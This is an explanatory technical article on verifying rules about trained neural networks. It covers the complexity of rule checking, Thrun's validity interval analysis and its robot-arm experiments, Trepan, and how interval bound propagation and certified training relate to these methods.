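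Wurm proves that checking any of these types is *co-NP-complete* for networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

For a false rule, the certificate describes a counterexample indirectly, by listing which ReLU units have a positive net input there and which of the rule's inequalities hold. This list determines whether each unit outputs its net input or 0, so all the constraints are linear and an algorithm can quickly check whether a matching input exists. Finding the right pattern of positive net inputs is hard because 100 ReLU units have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns.

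To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, Wurm translates the logic problem 3SAT into a question about a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. Two units represent the variable and its negation:

v = clip(2x − 1)  and  v̄ = clip(1 − 2x)

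If x is 1, then v = 1 and v̄ = 0, and if x is 0, it is the other way round. Each clause has a unit that adds up its three terms and clips the sum to at most 1. For q clauses c₁, …, c_q, the output is

max(0, c₁ + … + c_q − (q − 1))

Wurm builds clip out of ReLU units. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding input makes every clause unit 1, so the output is 1. If no assignment satisfies it, rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. That clause's three terms are 0 at the original input, because v is positive only when x is above 0.5 and v̄ only when x is below 0.5. The clause unit is therefore 0, the others add up to at most q − 1, and the output is 0.

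The rule "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is thus true exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Its condition is a single box and its conclusion is one bound on the output, so it has the form that Thrun's procedure tests. The output either reaches 1 somewhere or is 0 everywhere, so a threshold of 0.5 would work just as well, and the difficulty does not come from near ties.

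These networks need not be large. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a similar construction with 4n + 2m + 1 units besides the inputs, for n variables and m clauses. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 1,201 such units.

Validity interval analysis does badly on Wurm's 2025 construction, even if each clip counts as one unit. Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, each clause mentions three different variables, and the procedure assumes an output of at least 0.5. Each clause unit must then be at least 0.5, but any single term can still be 0 because the linear program can set all the other terms to 1. It can even set both a variable and its negation to 1, which no input can do. The intervals for the terms and inputs therefore stay at [0, 1], and the procedure leaves the true rule undecided. This happens even for the formula that contains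 all eight possible clauses over three variables, although trying eight assignments would settle it.

Deciding whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, so unless P = NP, every sound polynomial-time test misses some true rules, however it tracks relations between units. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Whether the two classes are equal is an open question.

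For a network with a single layer of weights and a monotone transfer function, linear programs can determine exactly whether a box rule holds. But Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a network can reach a given set of outputs is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even with only one hidden layer and one output. They also repaired flaws in an earlier proof for general networks.

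None of this shows that checking a rule takes exponential time. Until October 2026, that conclusion would have followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time is a polynomial multiplied by

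2^O(n log log n / √log n)

This grows more slowly than 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c, but faster than any polynomial. Fortnow notes that the algorithm does not carry over to all problems in NP, because translating them into 3SAT can add too many variables. He adds that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true. Whether rule checking needs exponential time is therefore open. The refutation also has no practical effect on verification. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

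Even less is certain about the logistic function, which Thrun's own networks used. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac, Zohar and colleagues studied networks that may combine ReLU, logistic and two other smooth kinds of units. They proved that an algorithm can settle all exact questions about such networks if and only if an algorithm can settle all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Tarski posed the second problem in the 1950s, and it was still open when they wrote. Allowing a small error in the answer makes the task more manageable. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) lists the logistic function among those for which a "robust" version of verification is NP-complete.

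### Sets of rules

Rule extraction usually aims to produce a set of rules, and Wurm also examines what such a set can achieve. Wurm calls a set of rules *consistent* if some network obeys all of them, which differs from Thrun's use of the word for intervals. A set is *exhaustive* if it allows at most one output for each input. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" form a consistent and exhaustive set, since only the function that is always 0 obeys both. Without the second rule, the set would not be exhaustive, because max(0, x) would also obey it.

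A set of rules is always consistent if the regions in their conditions are a positive distance apart and each conclusion is possible on its own. A ReLU network can then produce an allowed value on each region and connect the values in between. When regions overlap, the rules may conflict. Wurm proves that deciding consistency is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules. Deciding exhaustiveness is also co-NP-hard for these rules. Sets of monotonicity rules are always consistent and never exhaustive, because every constant function obeys them all.

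Wurm shows that a finite set of propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules can be consistent and exhaustive only if the network it describes is constant. If a ReLU network is not constant, its input space contains a cube on which its output changes linearly, small enough that each rule's condition holds either everywhere in the cube or nowhere in it. A second network can shift the points inside the cube along one axis, leaving the boundary in place, and then apply the original network. Every output it gives in the cube is also an output of the original network at some point in the cube, so all the rules still hold even though the two networks compute different functions.

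The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs. If the output is only a class, a finite list of rules can describe it completely. For example, "if x ≤ 0.5, the class is A" and "if x > 0.5, the class is B" together cover every input. The theorem only rules out replacing a non-constant numerical function with a finite list of such rules.

### From real numbers to a running program

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer has to round. If the smallest possible net input is 0.4999 and the linear programming software returns 0.5001, the new bound may exclude a real run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes how interval arithmetic avoids this problem in interval bound propagation by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. A program for validity interval analysis would need a similar safety margin around the results of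 its linear programs.

Rounding also affects the network itself when it runs. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes to 0 in double-precision arithmetic with rounding down, but to 1 if the computer subtracts the two large numbers first. Hardware that performs many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

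One remedy is to prove the rule with a margin. For network A, the negated conclusion could require a net input of at most 0.01 instead of at most 0. The procedure still reaches a contradiction, which proves that the net input is above 0.01 for every x in [0, 1]. The rule also holds for the running program if a separate calculation shows that rounding changes the net input by less than 0.01, regardless of the order in which the program adds its numbers. That calculation must be done for the specific network and machine, because rounding errors can be large when a network adds numbers of very different sizes.

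## How were candidate rules found, and what did the experiments show?

Validity interval analysis can test a rule, but another procedure has to generate it. As Craven points out, n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it. Twenty inputs give about 3.5 billion candidates, and real-valued inputs give infinitely many boxes. Thrun described two ways to search the candidates.

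### Growing a box from one example

*Specific-to-general* search starts from a single input, such as a training example that the network assigns to class C. A rule that covers only this point is trivial to confirm. The search then enlarges the box slightly and tests the rule for the larger box. If validity interval analysis proves the rule, the search keeps the larger box. Otherwise it returns to the previous box and tries a different enlargement.

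The final rule depends on the order in which the search widens the intervals. Suppose a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 assigns class C when x₁ + x₂ < 1, and the search starts at the point (0.2, 0.2). If it first widens the interval for x₁ as far as it can, x₁ ends up between 0 and almost 0.8. The interval for x₂ can then grow only downward, to [0, 0.2], so the box covers about 16% of the input space. If both upper bounds grow at the same rate, the box ends up about 0.5 by 0.5 and covers about 25%. Both rules are true, and neither box can be enlarged further. In Zilke's description, the search picks the input to widen at random, so two runs from the same example can produce different rules.

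A box can also stop growing because the test fails to confirm a true rule. In network B, the test succeeds only for ranges narrower than 0.5, so the search would stop at about that width and need more starting points to cover the rest.

### Splitting a box that is too general

*General-to-specific* search works in the opposite direction, starting with a list of two unproved rules, "everything is in C" and "nothing is in C". When the test proves a rule, the search removes it and its opposite from the list. When the test cannot prove a rule, the search replaces it with narrower rules that together cover the same region, for example by cutting the rule's box in two.

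For network B, this search would fail on the whole range and on both halves, but it would prove the rule for each of the four quarters. Together, these four rules are equivalent to the general rule that the test could not prove directly.

Thrun writes that the search continues until the list is empty and the rules describe the whole input domain. This is possible when the set of inputs is finite, because the pieces eventually shrink to single inputs, but it is usually impossible when inputs are continuous. For example, a unit with an input x in [0, 1] and net input 3x − 1 might assign class C when the net input is positive, so the boundary is at x = 1/3. The search proves that [0.5, 1] belongs to C, then that [0, 0.25] does not, then that [0.375, 0.5] does. After n rounds of halving, one piece of width 1/2ⁿ remains, and it always contains 1/3. A program therefore has to stop at some minimum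 width and leave that piece undecided.

With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow very quickly. Halving the range of each of 50 inputs just once produces about 10¹⁵ boxes.

According to Craven, Thrun grew boxes from examples for real-valued inputs and used breadth-first search for discrete inputs, testing all rules at one level of generality before moving to the next. Craven adds that Thrun described no search for problems with both kinds of input.

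Thrun also suggested taking candidates from a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, such as whether x₁ is above 0.5, and each path from the first test to an answer describes a box. A standard learning algorithm can build the tree from the network's training data, and validity interval analysis can then check each path as a rule. Some of these rules may be false, because the tree can disagree with the network, but the search begins with fairly simple rules that already fit the data. Thrun proposed this only as a possibility and used specific-to-general search in the paper's main experiment.

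### The robot arm

The experiment concerned a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a five-joint robot arm that stands on a table. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip and the angle of the hand to the table from the joint angles. Some combinations of joint angles would put the tip below the table's surface, so the real arm would hit the table and be damaged. Thrun called these combinations unsafe and the others safe, and looked for rules that described each group.

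A combination is safe when the predicted height z is at least 0, so the negated conclusion of a "safe" rule is that z is negative. Thrun drew random combinations of joint angles, and whenever no existing rule covered one, the search grew a new rule from it. The average results, for safe and unsafe rules together, were:

| Rules extracted | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by at least one rule |
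|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% |
| 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% |

These shares are fractions of the volume of the whole space of joint angles. The rules overlap heavily. The first ten would cover 97.9% of the space if they did not overlap, but they cover only 30.2%, so a covered point lies in more than three of them on average. After 10,000 rules, that average is about 40. The overlap makes the list repetitive but does not make any rule false.

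Later rules also contribute much less. The first ten add about three percentage points each, whereas the last 9,000 add about 0.0025 points each. Thrun found that starting points near the boundary between safe and unsafe produced narrow rules, and that points well inside a class often produced very general ones. From the joint angles (30°, 80°, 20°, 60°, −20°), the search arrived at this rule:

if a₂ ≤ 90.5° and a₃ ≤ 27.3°, the configuration is safe

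A box in five dimensions has ten bounds, two per joint. The search removed eight of them, leaving an easy-to-read rule that covers 17.1% of the space and holds for every combination of the three angles it leaves unbounded. However, the rule is proven only for the network's predictions. Thrun describes the network as a "considerably accurate" model of the arm, but where its prediction is too high, a rule could be true of the network and still let the real arm hit the table.

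Thrun attributes the incomplete coverage to the highly nonlinear boundary between the classes, and concludes that finitely many rules will never cover the space completely. Even a straight boundary causes this problem if it is slanted. Suppose a diagonal line divides a square into two classes, and we fill the area below it with n upright boxes of equal width. Each box leaves a small triangle uncovered under the diagonal, and together the triangles make up 1/(2n) of the square. This uncovered area is 5% of the square with ten boxes and 0.5% with a hundred, and it stays above zero for any finite number of boxes.

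Extra dimensions make this worse. In two dimensions, halving the width of the boxes along the boundary halves the uncovered area but takes twice as many boxes. In five dimensions, halving the uncovered volume takes about 2⁴ = 16 times as many boxes if the boundary depends on all five inputs. Some of the 15.6% still uncovered after 10,000 rules may also belong to true rules that the test could not prove.

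Thrun's paper contains two inconsistencies. The network has four inputs according to the text, but the arm has five joints and the example rule starts from five angles. If the network had five inputs, each round of the analysis needed 38 linear programs instead of 36. The text also states that, on average, 11 rules cover more than half of the space, but in the table 100 rules cover only 47.8%. The table seems more reliable. Ten rules cover 30.2%, so the eleventh would have to add about 20 percentage points, twice the average size of the first ten rules.

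### XOR and the MONK's problems

Zilke notes that Thrun's 1993 report includes rules extracted from an XOR network. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It is a common test case because a single layer of weights cannot represent it.

McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre, in *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, later tried validity interval analysis on XOR with code that Maire supplied. They added noise to the inputs to make them continuous, and obtained four rules. Four is the ideal number. If an input counts as true above 0.5, each class occupies two diagonally opposite quarters of the input square. These touch only at a corner, so any box that covered both would also include points of the other class.

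They also used Fisher's iris data, which consists of petal and sepal measurements for three kinds of iris. For comparison, they extracted rules from radial basis function networks. Each hidden unit in these networks responds to inputs near a particular centre and translates directly into one box, so the number of rules is known in advance. The ordinary networks needed fewer rules for XOR but more for the irises. Consistent with the robot arm results, McGarry and colleagues concluded that coverage with validity interval analysis depends on the search for candidates, which probably misses rules near class boundaries, especially in complex data.

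But their description of the test has the same problem as Zilke's. They write that convergence shows that an enlarged interval is consistent with the others, and they appear to treat this as confirmation. If their program worked that way, it did not prove the four XOR rules.

*The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) compares learning methods on three artificial tasks. Each task is to classify robots described by six attributes, such as head shape and jacket colour, which allow 432 different robots. A learning method is trained on some of the robots and has to classify all of them. Thrun trained networks by backpropagation, the usual gradient-based method, with and without weight decay, which discourages large weights.

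| Problem | A robot belongs to the class if | Training examples | Network accuracy without / with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its head and body have the same shape, or its jacket is red | 124 | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | exactly two of its six attributes have their first listed value | 169 | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or its jacket is not blue and its body is not an octagon | 122, about 5% with the wrong class | 93.1% / 97.2% |

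Thrun's 1995 paper reports, in a single sentence, that validity interval analysis extracted compact versions of the target concepts from the published weights. Problem 1 needs four rules: one for each of the three shapes that the head and body can share, and one for red jackets. Problem 2 needs 15 if the rules can use only "and", because there are 15 ways to choose two attributes out of six. With linear constraints, one equation could replace all 15 by requiring exactly two attributes to have their first value.

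Success on problem 3 is harder to interpret. Networks trained without weight decay misclassified about 30 of the 432 robots, and those trained with it misclassified about 12, so rules that matched the target concept exactly would describe these networks incorrectly. The MONK's problems also do not require a proof over a continuous region, since running a network on all 432 robots would show whether any rule about it holds.

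### Craven's criticism and Trepan

Craven's 1996 thesis calls validity interval analysis "perhaps the most general" of the methods it reviews. The method works with discrete and real-valued inputs and places few requirements on the network. But Craven thinks it scales badly because it lacks an efficient search and often produces rules that are too specific. Duch's overview of rule extraction, *Understanding the data*, also describes the method's rules as numerous and too specific, and Duch wonders whether anyone has used it much.

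Thrun acknowledged that searching without problem-specific knowledge could be very slow, and recommended combining the test with a more efficient search that Craven and Shavlik had published in 1994. Craven and Shavlik then developed Trepan, which does not include the proof.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes Trepan, an algorithm that chooses inputs, has the network classify them and fits a decision tree to the classifications. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as it moves down the tree, because each test divides the training data further. Trepan can generate more inputs that meet all the conditions leading to the current point in the tree and have the network label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

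The algorithm expands the most promising part of the tree first. It scores each node n, a point where the tree could ask another question, by

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those inputs on which the tree and the network agree. A node with 20% disagreement gets priority over one with 40% if more than twice as many inputs reach it. The questions can be m-of-n conditions, which keeps the trees small.

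Trepan stops expanding a node when there is high confidence that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik accepted a 5% risk that more than 5% of a node's inputs belonged to other classes. If exactly 5% did, 59 random queries would all return the main class with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A few dozen matching answers can therefore be enough to stop, even though some of the node's inputs may belong to other classes.

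Trepan was tested on four datasets, with each tree limited to 15 questions. C4.5, the standard tree learner used for comparison, learned directly from the training data. In the table below, accuracy is the share of test examples classified correctly, and fidelity is the share on which Trepan's tree agreed with the network.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Average questions in Trepan's tree |
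|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every dataset, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also had fewer questions, with ten for protein-coding DNA compared with 155 in C4.5's tree. But Trepan's promoter tree gave a different answer from its network on about one in seven test examples, and the tree does not show which ones.

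Thrun's proved rules describe the network correctly wherever they apply, but 10,000 rules are too many to read, and they leave 15.6% of the robot arm's space uncovered. Trepan gives an answer for every input in about ten questions, but some of its answers are wrong. The percentages are not directly comparable, because Thrun measured coverage by volume while Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples, which resemble the training data. A region that takes up much of the volume may contain hardly any real cases.

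A short tree is probably more useful to someone who wants a general idea of how a network diagnoses heart disease. But it would be a poor safety check for a robot arm, because 95% agreement with the network could still allow many collisions.

Craven and Shavlik note that Thrun could verify m-of-n rules but had no search that found concise rule sets. The paths in Trepan's trees could supply candidate rules for validity interval analysis to test. Because Trepan allows exceptions, many paths would probably fail as a whole and need further splitting, which would make the proved tree larger than the original.

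### Does every network have a short description?

Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". On this view, a better search could remove unnecessary rules, but for some networks even the shortest accurate list would be too long to read.

This can happen with parity. A parity network with n true-or-false inputs outputs "yes" when an odd number of them are true. Changing any single input changes the output, so a correct rule must specify every input. Each rule therefore covers only one combination, and describing all the "yes" cases takes 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. With 20 inputs, that is 524,288 rules, although a network with 20 hidden units can compute the function.

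This example depends on the rule language. A language that included the phrase "an odd number of" could describe the same network in one line. Thrun listed a more powerful rule language among the improvements the method needed, but each new kind of condition also needs a test that can prove it, and linear programs cannot directly express "an odd number of".

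## How close is it to interval bound propagation?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of inputs and computes an interval for every unit in one forward pass. It has no backward pass, and it uses the rule's conclusion only when it reaches the end of the network. Validity interval analysis includes the same calculation as one of its steps.

### IBP's formulas

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a layer's box by its centre and radius. If activation k lies in [aₖ, bₖ], then

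μₖ = (aₖ + bₖ)/2  and  rₖ = (bₖ − aₖ)/2

For a layer of weights with matrix W and biases θ, the intervals for the next layer's net inputs have

centre = Wμ + θ  and  radius = |W|r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A weight of −4 and a weight of 4 move the centre in opposite directions but widen the interval equally. The monotone transfer function then maps the two ends, which gives the next layer's activations the intervals [σ(centre − radius), σ(centre + radius)]. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives essentially the same formulas eight years later.

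The five-input unit from the first section has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₅ = 0. The free inputs, x₃ and x₄, have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, and the fixed ones have radius 0. The net input has centre 6 + 4 + 2 − 9 = 3 and radius 4 × 0.5 = 2, so its interval is [1, 5], as before.

When a network has one output unit per class, Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer of weights with the comparison between two classes. This lets them bound the difference between the two outputs directly, without computing a separate interval for each. Thrun's linear constraint on two net inputs has the same effect.

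### Gallant's test did this in 1993

As Craven describes it, Gallant's rule test sets the inputs in the rule to their required values and lets every other input take any allowed value. It computes the range of activations in the next layer, carries these ranges forward to the outputs, and accepts the rule only if the output ranges guarantee the class.

Craven gives no formulas for the test but notes that it treats the hidden units as independent. IBP also does this whenever it passes a box from one layer to the next. Gallant's rules applied to yes-or-no inputs, while IBP accepts any box of real numbers, but this difference hardly affects the arithmetic. A weighted sum reaches its smallest and largest values at the ends of the inputs' ranges, so an input that can only be 0 or 1 contributes the same extremes as one that can take any value from 0 to 1.

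Gallant's test, not Thrun's, is therefore the closest early match to IBP as a way of checking rules. A short derivation shows why Thrun's method is more powerful.

### Without an output constraint, the bounds are the same

Suppose that all the succeeding units have default intervals when validity interval analysis begins a forward phase. The only constraints left in its linear programs are aₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ bₖ for the preceding units. Each activation can then vary freely, whatever the others do, so we can minimise Σₖ wₖxₖ + θ one term at a time. A term with a positive weight is smallest at aₖ, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at bₖ. Since aₖ = μₖ − rₖ and bₖ = μₖ + rₖ, the total is

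min net = Σₖ wₖμₖ + θ − Σₖ |wₖ|rₖ

This is IBP's lower bound. The maximum has a plus sign in front of the last sum and equals IBP's upper bound. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) takes the same step. It defines a unit's interval by a minimum and a maximum over the box, then replaces both with explicit sums that need no optimisation.

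If the procedure starts at the input layer and works towards the output, its first forward pass therefore produces IBP's intervals. The backward phase then changes nothing, because the new bounds on the succeeding units are the extremes over the whole box, and every point in the box already satisfies them. Each preceding activation can still reach both ends of its interval. The procedure converges after one round, but it has to solve many linear programs to get intervals that IBP computes with a few multiplications.

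### With the negated conclusion, Thrun's method proves at least as much

The two methods can differ only when the test includes the negated conclusion. The linear programs then contain all of IBP's constraints and possibly more. Adding constraints cannot lower a minimum or raise a maximum, so after a full forward pass each interval lies within the one IBP computes for the same unit.

Suppose IBP proves a rule. Then its output interval contains no value that the negated conclusion allows. The interval from validity interval analysis lies inside IBP's interval, so it contains no such value either, and the procedure reaches a contradiction. With exact arithmetic, validity interval analysis therefore proves every rule that IBP proves on the same box.

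The reverse does not hold. For network A, validity interval analysis proves the rule over the whole input range, and IBP does not.

### How many pieces each method needs

IBP can also prove the rule for network A if we cut the input range into pieces and test each one. Let a piece run from l to l + w. The smallest value of h₁ in this piece is l, and the smallest value of h₂ is 1 − l − w. IBP combines the two, although they occur at opposite ends of the piece:

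2l + 2(1 − l − w) − 1.5 = 0.5 − 2w

This lower bound is positive only if w is less than 1/4. With four equal pieces, the bound is exactly 0, so IBP needs five.

Network B, which has two copies of each hidden unit, also needs five pieces with IBP. Each copy has a weight of 1 instead of 2, so their contributions to the lower bound add up to the same total. Validity interval analysis, by contrast, proves the rule for network A in one piece but needs three for network B, because each piece must be narrower than 1/2. A program that repeatedly halves the range would need eight pieces for IBP on either network and four for validity interval analysis on network B.

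Cutting always works eventually if the rule holds with some margin. Suppose the true output net input is at least m everywhere in the region, where m is above 0. Xiang and colleagues prove that IBP's output interval is at most K times as wide as the input box, where K is a constant that depends on the weights and the steepness of the transfer functions. If a piece is narrower than m/K, IBP's interval for it is therefore narrower than m. The interval also contains at least one true value, which is m or more, so the whole interval lies above 0 and IBP proves the rule for that piece. For network A, m is 0.5 and K is 4, so IBP is guaranteed to succeed on pieces narrower than 1/8. The actual limit is larger, at 1/4, because the true value lies in the middle of the interval.

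With enough splitting, IBP can therefore prove any true rule that validity interval analysis can, except for rules that hold with no margin. Validity interval analysis may need fewer boxes, though, which could matter a great deal with many inputs because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs split. Cutting each of ten inputs into five parts produces about 9.8 million boxes, while cutting each into three produces 59,049.

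A rule's conclusion can also help IBP without changing any of its bounds. Xiang and colleagues split a box only if its output interval overlaps the forbidden outputs. In their experiments, this took about 3% to 7% of the computation that an earlier simulation-based method needed for the same problem.

### The price of the linear programs

IBP uses two matrix products per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii. Gowal and colleagues say the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

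For two neighbouring layers of a thousand units each, IBP performs about two million multiplications. Thrun's procedure solves 4,000 linear programs, each containing all one million weights between the layers. Just reading every weight once per program would take four billion operations, 2,000 times as many as IBP performs, and solving the programs takes far more. The largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on small colour photographs has about 230,000 hidden units, so one round of validity interval analysis on it would require more than 900,000 linear programs for a single box.

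IBP takes less computation even for network A. Thrun's procedure reaches its contradiction at about the 25th linear program, whereas IBP needs five forward passes with a handful of multiplications each. When the bias in network A is −1.98, the margin is only 0.02, and IBP needs 101 pieces while validity interval analysis needs about 50 rounds of 12 linear programs. With one input, the linear programs are hard to justify. They could be worth the extra computation when there are too many inputs to cut and the output constraint removes a large part of the box, but none of Thrun's published experiments compares the two approaches.

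A sensible program would combine the two methods. It could use IBP's formulas for the first forward pass, which needs no linear programs while the hidden intervals have their default values. It could then use linear programming only if the output interval still overlaps the negated conclusion.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

Thrun took the network as given and tried to get better bounds. The people who developed IBP in 2018 mostly kept the crude bounds and changed the network until those bounds became tight.

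This is possible because IBP's bounds are differentiable almost everywhere. In the formula for the smallest net input, each weight multiplies one endpoint of an interval, so the derivative of the bound with respect to that weight is that endpoint. Backpropagation can then adjust the weights to raise the lower bound, just as it normally adjusts them to reduce training error.

A variation on network A shows what such training can achieve. Let both hidden units have output weight v ≥ 0, and let the output unit have bias c. The hidden activations always add up to 1, so the true net input is v + c. IBP's lower bound over the whole range is c, because its calculation allows both activations to be 0 at once. In network A, v is 2 and c is −1.5. If training changed v to 0 and c to 0.5, the network would compute the same function, but IBP's lower bound would rise from −1.5 to the true value of 0.5,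 because the output would no longer depend on two activations whose changes cancel out.

The optimal value of a linear program also usually has a derivative, so one could in principle train a network by differentiating through validity interval analysis. But training repeats the calculation for every example, many thousands of times, and solving hundreds of thousands of linear programs per example would be far too slow.

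### Interval training in 1991

Researchers trained networks on boxes well before 2018. In 1991, Omae, Fujioka and colleagues, including Hisao Ishibuchi and Hideo Tanaka, wanted to classify data whose values fluctuate or are hard to measure precisely. In *Learning Algorithms of Neural Networks for Interval-Valued Data*, they represented each example as a box and sent it through a network of logistic units using the same interval arithmetic as IBP. For each box, they minimised the largest squared error over the output interval, which is the error at the lower end if the target is 1 and at the upper end if the target is 0.

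In one experiment, Omae and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units on six boxes with two attributes each, three boxes per group. After 2,000 iterations per box, the output intervals were [0.99, 1.00], [1.00, 1.00] and [0.96, 1.00] for the first group, and [0.00, 0.02] for all three boxes in the second. They described this as correct classification, but it also proves six rules, one per box, because apart from rounding, the output for any point in a box cannot fall on the wrong side of 0.5.

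They also tried ordinary backpropagation on the corners of the boxes. The network classified every corner correctly but not every whole box. They noted that adding midpoints would help but would require 3ⁿ points for a box with n attributes. In another test, they minimised only the smallest error over each output interval. The total error became very small, but the network again failed to classify every box correctly, because one good point per box was enough to satisfy this objective.

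Similar work soon followed. Hernández, Espí and colleagues (1993) extended backpropagation with interval arithmetic to combine measured samples with expert knowledge and to handle "don't care attributes". Presumably, an expert's rule could then serve as a training example, with a full interval for each attribute the rule doesn't specify. Kwon, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1993), in *Nonlinear mapping of interval vectors by neural networks*, trained networks whose inputs and targets were both intervals. In *Neural Networks with Interval Weights for Nonlinear Mappings of Interval Vectors*, they also made the weights intervals.

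The main ingredients of IBP existed by 1993, but in separate work. Gallant used forward intervals to prove rules about trained networks, and Omae and colleagues used them to train networks on imprecise data.

### Certified training since 2018

The later work was instead motivated by small changes to an image, often invisible to people, that can make a network misclassify it. Attacks that search for such changes can miss them. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" for which a standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no error, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a "two".

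*Certified training* is meant to produce networks for which a verifier can rule out such errors. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) presented several differentiable ways to compute bounds, which balance speed and precision differently. Gowal and colleagues then showed that plain intervals, which need the least computation, could outperform more precise methods with the right training.

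The loss function in interval bound propagation combines the ordinary error on an image with a worst-case error, which is computed by giving the correct class its lowest possible score and all other classes their highest. Using the worst-case error from the start made training unstable. Training therefore begins with the ordinary error alone. The weight on the worst-case error then rises gradually until both errors count equally, and the size of the box grows slowly from zero.

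The box contains every image whose pixel values differ from the original by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of test images without a proof fell from 3.67% in the best earlier work to 2.23% for ε = 0.1, and from 19.32% to 8.05% for ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% for ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues obtained these figures by checking the trained networks with an exact solver rather than relying on IBP's own bounds. They gave the solver ten minutes per image and counted an image as a failure if neither the solver nor a simpler fallback method could produce a proof.

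These boxes are tiny compared with Thrun's. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a box with ε = 0.1 takes up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of the input space, whereas the robot arm rule quoted earlier covers 17.1% of its space. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) call a property local if it concerns the neighbourhood of a particular input, as the MNIST box does, and global otherwise. IBP is workable here because the boxes are narrow, and its errors can grow larger in wide ones.

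Recent methods combine IBP with *adversarial training*, which trains a network on the most harmful changes an attack can find. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents one such method, AD-CERT. It first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A second network then learns to give the same answers on attacked images as the teacher gives on the originals, while an IBP term keeps its bounds tight. In the table, "accuracy" is measured on unaltered test images, and "certified" is the share of test images for which a verifier proved that no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. TinyImageNet is a harder photograph collection with more classes.

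| Dataset | ε | Plain IBP: accuracy / certified | AD-CERT: accuracy / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

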